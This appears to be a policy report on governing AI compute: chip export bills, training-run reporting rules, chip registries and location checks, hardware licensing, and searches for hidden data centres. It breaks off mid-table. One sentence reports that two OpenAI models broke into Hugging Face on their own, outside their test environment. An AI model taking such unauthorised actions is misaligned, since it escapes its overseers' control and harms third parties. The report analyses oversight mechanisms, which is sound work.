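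The AI OVERWATCH Act would address the sponsor's own exceptions by writing limits on exports of the most capable chips into law and requiring the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. By mid-July 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of both bills, along with the Chip Security Act. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported on 15 July that all three would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. The OVERWATCH version in that package would ban sales of chips such as Blackwells for 18 months, down from two years. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had voted against opening debate on the defence bill, for unrelated reasons. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

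### How much China can make for itself

Even if every ally applied the same controls, China could still use chips made by its own companies. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about 750,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300-equivalents. A B300 is worth roughly 2.3 to 3.8 H100s, depending on the number format, so this range equals 140,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents. The same source puts American production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, which would make Huawei's output 1 to 2% of the American total.

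Huawei's chips are also slower. According to Feith's testimony, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. A developer can partly make up for slow chips by using more of them, but that takes more electricity, more networking and more of the factory capacity that China is short of.

Domestic production is therefore still a poor substitute for the imports the controls block, though Huawei's output can grow even while its share of the world total falls.

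### Do the controls slow or speed Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls have created demand for Huawei's chips that Chinese industrial policy could not create alone. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips and would have kept buying them. Once they could not rely on the supply, they had a reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and awkward software, and their orders and bug reports help Huawei improve both. The lost sales also leave American companies with less money to spend on staying ahead.

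Feith replies that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. It built strong industries in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without being prompted by comparable American restrictions. In AI chips, he argues, the restrictions deny Chinese companies the time, tools, knowledge and scale they need, so relaxing them would help China's effort without removing the motive for it. He also cites executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have said a shortage of advanced chips is their main constraint.

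The examples from other industries show that China can pursue self-sufficiency without export controls, but controls could still strengthen its motive. The complaints about shortages are better evidence, but they show only that the controls hurt now. Nobody can observe how good Huawei's chips would be if Nvidia had sold freely in China since 2022.

Beijing's apparent reluctance to accept H200s weakens the critics' case in one respect. If the Chinese government will keep foreign chips out to protect Huawei, lifting the American controls would not necessarily return the market to Nvidia. The reluctance also suggests that Chinese officials agree with the critics that Huawei benefits from having fewer foreign competitors.

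Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. Restricting finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, which probably encourages self-sufficiency. Restricting equipment and memory limits how many chips Chinese factories can make, and has so far kept China from becoming self-sufficient at the frontier. If the United States withholds its chips while Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling chipmaking machines, Chinese chipmakers will have both a protected market and the means to supply it.

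## Can a registry of large training runs work if some developers do not register?

Export controls limit who gets chips, while a training registry is meant to show a government how developers use the chips they have. The registry relies on developers to report their own runs. It can still be useful if it is incomplete, but the government needs a reliable way to detect unregistered runs, and present laws don't provide one.

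### What developers have to report

Four sets of rules use or have used a training-compute threshold to decide who must report. Most are disclosure laws rather than registries of training runs.

| Rule | Status | Who reports | What and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing they will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
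| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report at each release; critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report at each release; critical incidents within 72 hours; company statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing the statement |
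| US Executive Order 14110 | Ended January 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; operators of very large clusters | Planned and current training, security measures, test results | None in the order itself |

The EU's rule comes closest to a registry of training runs. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current legal text, requires a provider to show in its notice that the model meets the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate chips in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will qualify. A provider may argue that its model is safe despite its size. The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, and must publish a list of all models it considers a systemic risk.

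These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires less disclosure about training. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. None of the required documents has to state how much compute a model took, so the office may not learn of a large training run until the developer uses or releases the model.

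The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and adds a register. Registration opened on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)), and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Developers above the $500 million threshold must file a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of those who have filed. The register covers companies, so a developer with one large model would fill in the same form as a developer with ten. The office in charge may add reporting requirements by regulation.

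The revoked federal order required companies to tell the government about current and planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected the model's weights, and what they found in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Of the four rules, only this one would have given the government information about both large training runs and the places where they could happen.

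A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's rule, but only $1 million for a violation in California. Both state laws fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and ignore its reporting duties without facing a fine under either law.

Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. A single Act of Congress could override all three state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. The federal government could therefore end the states' reporting duties as well as its own.

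### Why regulators count compute

All four rules sort models by training compute, which is only a rough guide to danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as an easy first filter for picking out the few models worth examining closely. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. The burden also falls mainly on companies that can afford it, because large training runs are expensive.

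Capability tests indicate danger better than training compute does, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

They also consider the threshold hard to evade, since a developer that uses less compute to stay below it usually gets a weaker model. This is true if the training method stays the same, but Ansari lists distillation among the ways around a threshold. The several-fold saving Epoch AI estimated could bring a 10²⁶ FLOP run well below the American thresholds, though not below the EU's.

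Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is to select models for closer examination. If it selects a harmless model, the developer only does some unnecessary testing. Their reply is less convincing about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody examines those more closely. The number of such models will grow as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

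Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also bring in smaller developers and make oversight more expensive. Experience may also show that models of a certain size are safe, which would be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The AI Act allows changes but has no automatic formula for them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

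Regulators also have to decide which computation counts. Heim and Koessler favoured counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and 14% in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes a running total impractical. But California and New York count a developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital to the EU's AI Act adds the generation of synthetic data. Since Heim and Koessler wrote, developers have begun training models extensively in reasoning, so the broader definitions now look safer, even if they are harder to check.

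### Which developers the law can reach

A government can regulate a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they supply the European market. New York's law covers any frontier model that is developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A company that earns $1 billion a year in Europe will probably notify the Commission rather than leave, but one that earns nothing there has much less reason to notify it.

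A Chinese laboratory that serves only Chinese customers does not have to notify the Commission of its training runs, however large they are. Governments' own projects can also be exempt. New York's definition of a "person" includes companies and other nongovernmental organisations, but not state laboratories.

Models that a developer keeps for itself are a larger gap in Europe than in California or New York. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes research, development and prototyping before a model is released there. A developer could apparently train a model above the threshold and use it for its own research for a year without notifying the Commission. California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of internal use. Reports are due every three months, but California lets a developer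 choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

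When developers publish weights from abroad, the main difficulty is enforcing the Act. Its definition of a provider includes those who supply a model free of charge, so a Chinese company that releases a large open model to European users may well owe a notice. If the company doesn't send one, the Commission can designate the model anyway. But the company may have no European revenue to lose, and an order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

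### Who signed the European code

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). No major Chinese developer was on the list.

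The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many large training runs are covered. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, and many of the 21 signatories are small companies that probably have no such model. xAI, which carried out the largest training run known in mid-2026, signed that chapter, so its partial signature adds more to coverage of large runs than several full signatures from small companies.

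A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. The absence of Chinese developers is harder to interpret, because the list doesn't show whether they intend to comply by other means or to ignore the Act.

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent to test their models before release. Ansari notes that this avoids the problem of outdated thresholds, but leaves open how anyone would verify compliance if a developer stopped cooperating.

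### Why a register needs a second count

If developers carry out twelve large training runs but register only eight, the registry alone will not show that four are missing. To find them, the authority needs figures from someone other than the developers.

The registry's operators could start by comparing the computation used in declared runs with the amount that known chips can supply. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they supply about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If developers declare eight runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is left over, enough for four more runs of that size. But the developers could also have used the remaining computation for experiments or for answering customers' questions.

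The answer changes a good deal with the assumed efficiency:

| Share of peak speed achieved | FLOP available in a year | Left after eight declared runs | Further runs of 10²⁶ FLOP that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 40% | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| 50% | 1.58 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 7 |

This subtraction sets an upper limit on undeclared training, but it can't show that any took place. The limit would be tight only if declared training filled nearly all the available time, which is unlikely because AI companies use most of their compute for other things.

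The method cannot work for the world as a whole. The 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could supply about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, enough for 2,500 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A single hidden run of that size would use 0.04% of the year's supply, far less than the uncertainty in the number of chips. An authority would have to make the comparison site by site, which requires a record of where the chips are and some evidence of what each site has been doing.

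The 2023 federal order would have supplied part of this by requiring reports on clusters, but its reporting threshold was high. A site with 90,000 H100s would not have had to report its cluster, even though it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

Employees are another source of information, since a large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers or violations, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who only maintains the training cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

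### What cloud companies can see

To bill their customers, cloud companies already record the type of chips used, the hours of use, the connections between chips, and the power and network capacity that a job takes. Customer checks like those banks carry out would add the customer's identity, owners, key staff, and stated purpose. The 2023 order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

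Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. At 40% efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. If the company warned the regulator at half that number, the regulator could check whether the customer had declared a run and, if not, ask what the customer was doing.

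Each cloud company sees only its customers' use of its own chips, so a customer that divided the same run equally among three companies would use 23 million hours with each and trigger no warning. To detect this, the companies would have to send their totals to a common authority, which would have to recognise the same customer in all three sets of records. That becomes difficult when the companies are in different countries.

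Chip-hours also don't distinguish training from other uses. Researchers have built software that identifies AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Suppose no customers disguise their work, ten of 1,000 large customers are training models, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the customers who are training models and about 50 who are not. A regulator could reasonably send all of these customers a letter, but could not fine any of them on that evidence.

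Customer checks work best for developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because their cloud companies could confirm or contradict what they declare. When Google or Meta trains a model on its own chips, it also keeps the records, so an authority would need evidence from someone else, such as the chip manufacturer or the local electricity supplier.

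## Can chips be tracked from the factory to the data centre?

A chip manufacturer knows how many chips it has made and who first bought them, but often not where they went next. A chip registry would extend these records to cover each chip's whole life, and location checks would test whether the records are true. Both could work with existing technology, but mechanisms to disable missing chips are mostly still designs.

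### Keeping a record of every chip

A chip registry is a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry as part of a system for halting large training runs. It could work in four steps:

1. The factory gives each chip a unique number, and the packaging plant records that number again when it adds the memory. Each finished chip contains a known number of memory stacks, so the memory makers' sales provide an independent check on the total.
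2. Buyer and seller both report every transfer, and the registry changes the holder's name only if the two reports agree.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the record.
4. Holders report chips that they lose or scrap, and show inspectors the remains. Without this last step, anyone could explain a missing chip by saying it had broken.

The spot checks can be small. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the formula for independent risks gives a 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of noticing, whether the stock is 100,000 chips or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing from a stock of a million. To detect a defector holding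 a given number of missing chips, inspectors therefore have to check more chips as the world's stock grows.

A registry could cover almost all new chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of them. It could not reliably cover chips already sold, since the first buyer may have resold them and nobody will voluntarily register a smuggled chip. The five American companies that owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 could register theirs, but the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China would stay unregistered.

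This gap would matter less for some purposes as the world's stock of compute grew. If the stock keeps growing 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, chips made after the registry opened would supply 60 to 70% of all compute after one year and 84 to 91% after two. The unregistered chips would still work, though, so a registry that starts late is better at preserving a lead than at keeping every defector below a fixed amount of compute.

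### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A registry entry says where a chip should be. To check it from a distance, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. The server uses a matching public key, which the manufacturer recorded when it made the chip, to confirm that the right chip answered. It also measures how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

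maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. It is probably much closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A smuggler can add to the delay but cannot cut it below the time light needs, so a distant chip cannot pass for a nearby one as long as the key stays secret. A chip that is in the right place may still fail the test if its reply is delayed.

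The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be outside mainland China. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within one millisecond to show the same thing. A lawful data centre across town could miss that limit if its internet traffic took an indirect route. The method's accuracy therefore depends on having enough trusted servers close to the chips.

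Engineers have shown that the method works on a small scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that a few generalist software engineers built a version for the H100 in several weeks, using readily available software. Nvidia announced a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, but that Nvidia would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

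A demonstration on a few chips cannot show how often the check would fail across millions. Suppose 1% of a million chips are broken, switched off or disconnected in a given week. Officials would have to account for 10,000 chips that did not respond, and any smuggled ones would be among them. A registry of repairs and scrapped chips would shorten that list.

The check also does not identify who is using the chip. A Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese developer would pass every time. If someone extracted a chip's private key, another device could respond to the check in its place.

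The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the software should in principle work on Nvidia chips already sold abroad. Lawful owners could install it and account for their chips, but smugglers would have no reason to.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring checks of this kind. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted to include in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

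*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes the Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would also have to approve the bill.

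The most detailed terms are in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered for the defence bill in June, though later negotiations may have changed some of them. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to recommend methods and a year to issue final rules. Exporters would then have to secure every advanced data-centre chip they sent abroad with a "chip security mechanism", meaning some reliable way to tell whether anyone has diverted it to a forbidden destination. Commerce could accept any of these:

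- periodic audits at the buyer's site
- statements from an American or other reliable company that it can account for all its chips
- timed replies to a trusted server
- other methods that give significant confidence

Company statements suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia, since the amendment requires such a company to keep continuous control of the chips. Audits are weaker. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a chip holder could prepare for the visit. Replica servers like those in the alleged Supermicro scheme might fool an auditor, but they have no private keys, so they could not pass a timed check.

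Lawmakers have weakened the bill since they introduced it. Rehman found that the main deadline had gone from 180 days to a year, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The June amendment loosened the committee's text further. In March, the bill required Commerce's rule to make companies report chips that failed a check, but the amended bill says only that the rule "may" do so. This is a serious loss, because the authorities can't act on failed checks they never hear about.

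The amendment would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. This record would be most of a chip registry. The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, where most AI compute has ended up.

The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put them at $12 million through 2031, for the equivalent of ten extra staff to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. These tasks do not include auditing data centres. Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia will produce nearly 19 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so ten officials would have to rely mainly on automatic checks and companies' statements. The budget office's estimate leaves out the cost of meeting new conditions on export licences, so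 it gives little idea of what Nvidia and its customers would pay.

### The arguments over tracking

Supporters of tracking say the government is trying to enforce export controls without knowing where the chips are, an argument that Dorsey (2026), a former Heritage Foundation analyst, makes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The original bill, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga in 2025, also said that tracking could let the United States relax other controls and send larger shipments to partner countries. The June amendment accordingly asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls for chips that carry a security mechanism.

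The industry's first objection is that the technology is unproven. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill and has designed chips, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop".

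Trade associations also want someone to validate the technology globally before the law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody will deploy it globally until a law requires them to. The amendment could avoid this problem by letting Commerce set different requirements for different regions. Commerce could start with Malaysia and Singapore, for example, and measure how often chips that haven't been diverted fail verification.

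Nvidia is also concerned that foreign customers may buy from someone else if they suspect American chips of containing a backdoor, a hidden means of access, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Transformer replies that neither timing a signal nor the Act requires a backdoor. The June text also says that Commerce need not require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware.

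Security critics worry more narrowly that any new software on a chip could contain flaws for attackers to exploit. The chip's reply reveals little more than a signed number and a time, but a foreign customer still has to trust that the code does nothing else. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft barred mechanisms that would weaken cybersecurity and postponed more intrusive ones until after a study.

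Without a kill switch, a smuggled chip would keep working after it failed a check. The Act would therefore deter smuggling mainly by exposing the buyers and middlemen who lost track of their chips. That exposure could still matter a good deal, because fines deter smugglers only if authorities catch enough of their shipments.

### Licences that expire

Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Before the Chip Security Act, he had told Reuters that unlicensed chips should not start up.

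In one version, called offline licensing, a regulator signs a digital licence that allows a particular chip to do a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works and stops when the allowance runs out. The owner can load the next licence from a file, so the chip needs no internet connection and the regulator does not see what it computes.

James Petrie proposed in 2024 that chipmakers could deliver this through an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Chips such as the H100 appear to have the necessary security features already. But someone with physical access to the chip and the right equipment might defeat the check.

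Another of Petrie's designs, which Ansari describes, would build the check into the chip itself, using thousands of small security blocks that each control part of the essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each would be exposed on the chip's surface. Ansari classes such on-chip metering as needing research and notes the lack of working prototypes. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

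The length of the licence determines how much computing a defector can do before the licence expires. At 40% efficiency, 10,000 H100s with new three-month licences could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. With two-week licences they could perform about 5 × 10²⁴. Short licences would also mean that a quitter's imported chips stopped working within weeks instead of lasting for years. But short licences would make every customer more dependent on the issuer, and a late renewal could shut down an honest data centre.

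### Hardware that can prove what it did

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for the British research agency ARIA. An AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

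The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into a signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. They could also enforce rules, for example by halting a large training run that has no valid licence, or by disabling a chip if its owner does not install a firmware update every three months.

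Parts of this system exist, but the full version is only a design. Nvidia already sells chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and can verify some facts about the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the full system is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much speed would be lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor, which would also be a single point of failure. Much like nuclear inspectors, Ansari would accept hardware for treaties that someone could break, as long as it reliably shows signs of tampering.

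The tools require different kinds of trust in the chipmaker and others:

| Tool | Stage reached | Trust it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed; chipmakers hold some of the records | The chipmaker reports its full output |
| Location check | Demonstrated on H100s | The chipmaker protects the keys and adds no hidden functions; the servers report honestly |
| Offline licence in firmware | Designed for existing chips | The chipmaker's firmware is sound; the issuer does not withhold licences unfairly |
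| Offline licence in silicon | Designed, without a working prototype | As for firmware, and the circuits match the published design |
| FlexHEG | Designed; some components exist | The factory follows the open design; those who set the rules do not abuse them |

A Chinese customer has little reason to place this trust in Nvidia or an American licensing office. Petrie and colleagues would therefore make the flexHEG design fully open source, let every party monitor the supply chain and, if necessary, require a quorum of states to approve changes to the rules. A quorum short of unanimity would prevent any one government from switching off another's data centres or vetoing a rule change.

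### Chips made outside the system

Every tool in the table depends on the chipmaker's cooperation, so Huawei's chips will carry none of them unless China agrees. One month of Huawei's 2026 output, about 62,500 H100-equivalents, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 46 days if the chips were in one cluster and ran at 40% efficiency.

If China did join, the other members could monitor Huawei's supply chain as China monitored Nvidia's. China could still leave and start making chips without the devices. Its imported chips would stop working when they next missed a licence or update, but its own factories would keep producing. The United States would be even less constrained if Nvidia held the keys, because Washington could order the company to license American data centres over other members' objections. These tools therefore restrain a country that imports all its chips much more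 than one that makes them. They could help a lot to prevent diversion through Malaysia, but would help less to hold a major power to a treaty it no longer wants.

The stronger tools would also take years to deploy. Ansari cites estimates for on-chip mechanisms which imply that a programme started now would have enough chips in use between 2032 and 2034. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a task that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2 × 10²³ by mid-2032. Twenty ordinary H100s bought before the programme began could do that in a year.

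The June version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce waive the tracking requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem with foreign chips that other export controls had not solved. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The United States could therefore stop requiring exporters to track American chips if Huawei or another company outside the system sold enough untracked chips abroad.

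## Could inspectors find a hidden data centre or a forbidden training run?

Chip tracking starts at the factory, so it does little about chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten divided the enforcement of a compute agreement into three tasks: keeping new chips inside the regime, finding hidden capacity, and checking what declared sites do with their chips. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and asked which would stop working as the compute needed for a violation fell. They concluded that finding hidden capacity would fail first.

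The other two tasks concern chips that inspectors know about. New chips come from a few factories, and members could halt production at any factory they cannot monitor. At a declared data centre, inspectors can check individual chips, and the operator can cut the power if nobody can tell what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these fallbacks technically reliable, leaving aside whether a government would accept them. A search for hidden chips has no such fallback, and it gets harder as the site needed for a violation gets smaller. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and could be in any of a larger number of buildings.

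If every new chip entered the regime, inspectors would need to search only once, when the agreement began. But any chips they missed would become more useful as algorithms improved.

### Searching by satellite and paper trail

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents). Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, so a fuller search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

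Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a very high one, since a million H100-equivalents in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks.

Satellites can search a country without its permission, and cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but may need cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. Smaller sites are less conspicuous:

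| H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor units; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

The estimate that satellites work above about 10 megawatts rests on one open study, by Joshua Clymer. His classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Since the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the classifier's limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge their reliance on a single study, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites.

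These results are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be deliberately hidden, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They describe their work on concealment as limited and its conclusions as very uncertain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubt that inspectors could rely on finding secret data centres. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but would put more effort into tracking the chips.

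### Searching through the electricity grid

Koopmanschap and Barten expect electricity records to be of little help with small sites, because a 100-kilowatt load is normal for a mid-sized business. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, because he considers when a building uses power as well as how much it uses:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

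A training cluster runs day and night, so its load factor (average power use divided by peak use) is close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business, which closes at night. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings above 0.9 to visit. Fifty kilowatts is enough to run and cool about 30 H100s.

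Utilities have already found hidden loads this small. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from its power lines and its customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, and BC Hydro cut the annual theft by over 80%. This method would not reveal a hidden AI cluster whose operators paid for their electricity, because there would be no gap between the two sets of readings. Inspectors would have to recognise the cluster by its pattern of use.

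That pattern is harder to recognise if the chips are inside a larger business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall therefore calculated how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network within two years. In this version each site has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered:

| Size of the covert run | Sites it needs | Inspections a year |
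|---|---|---|
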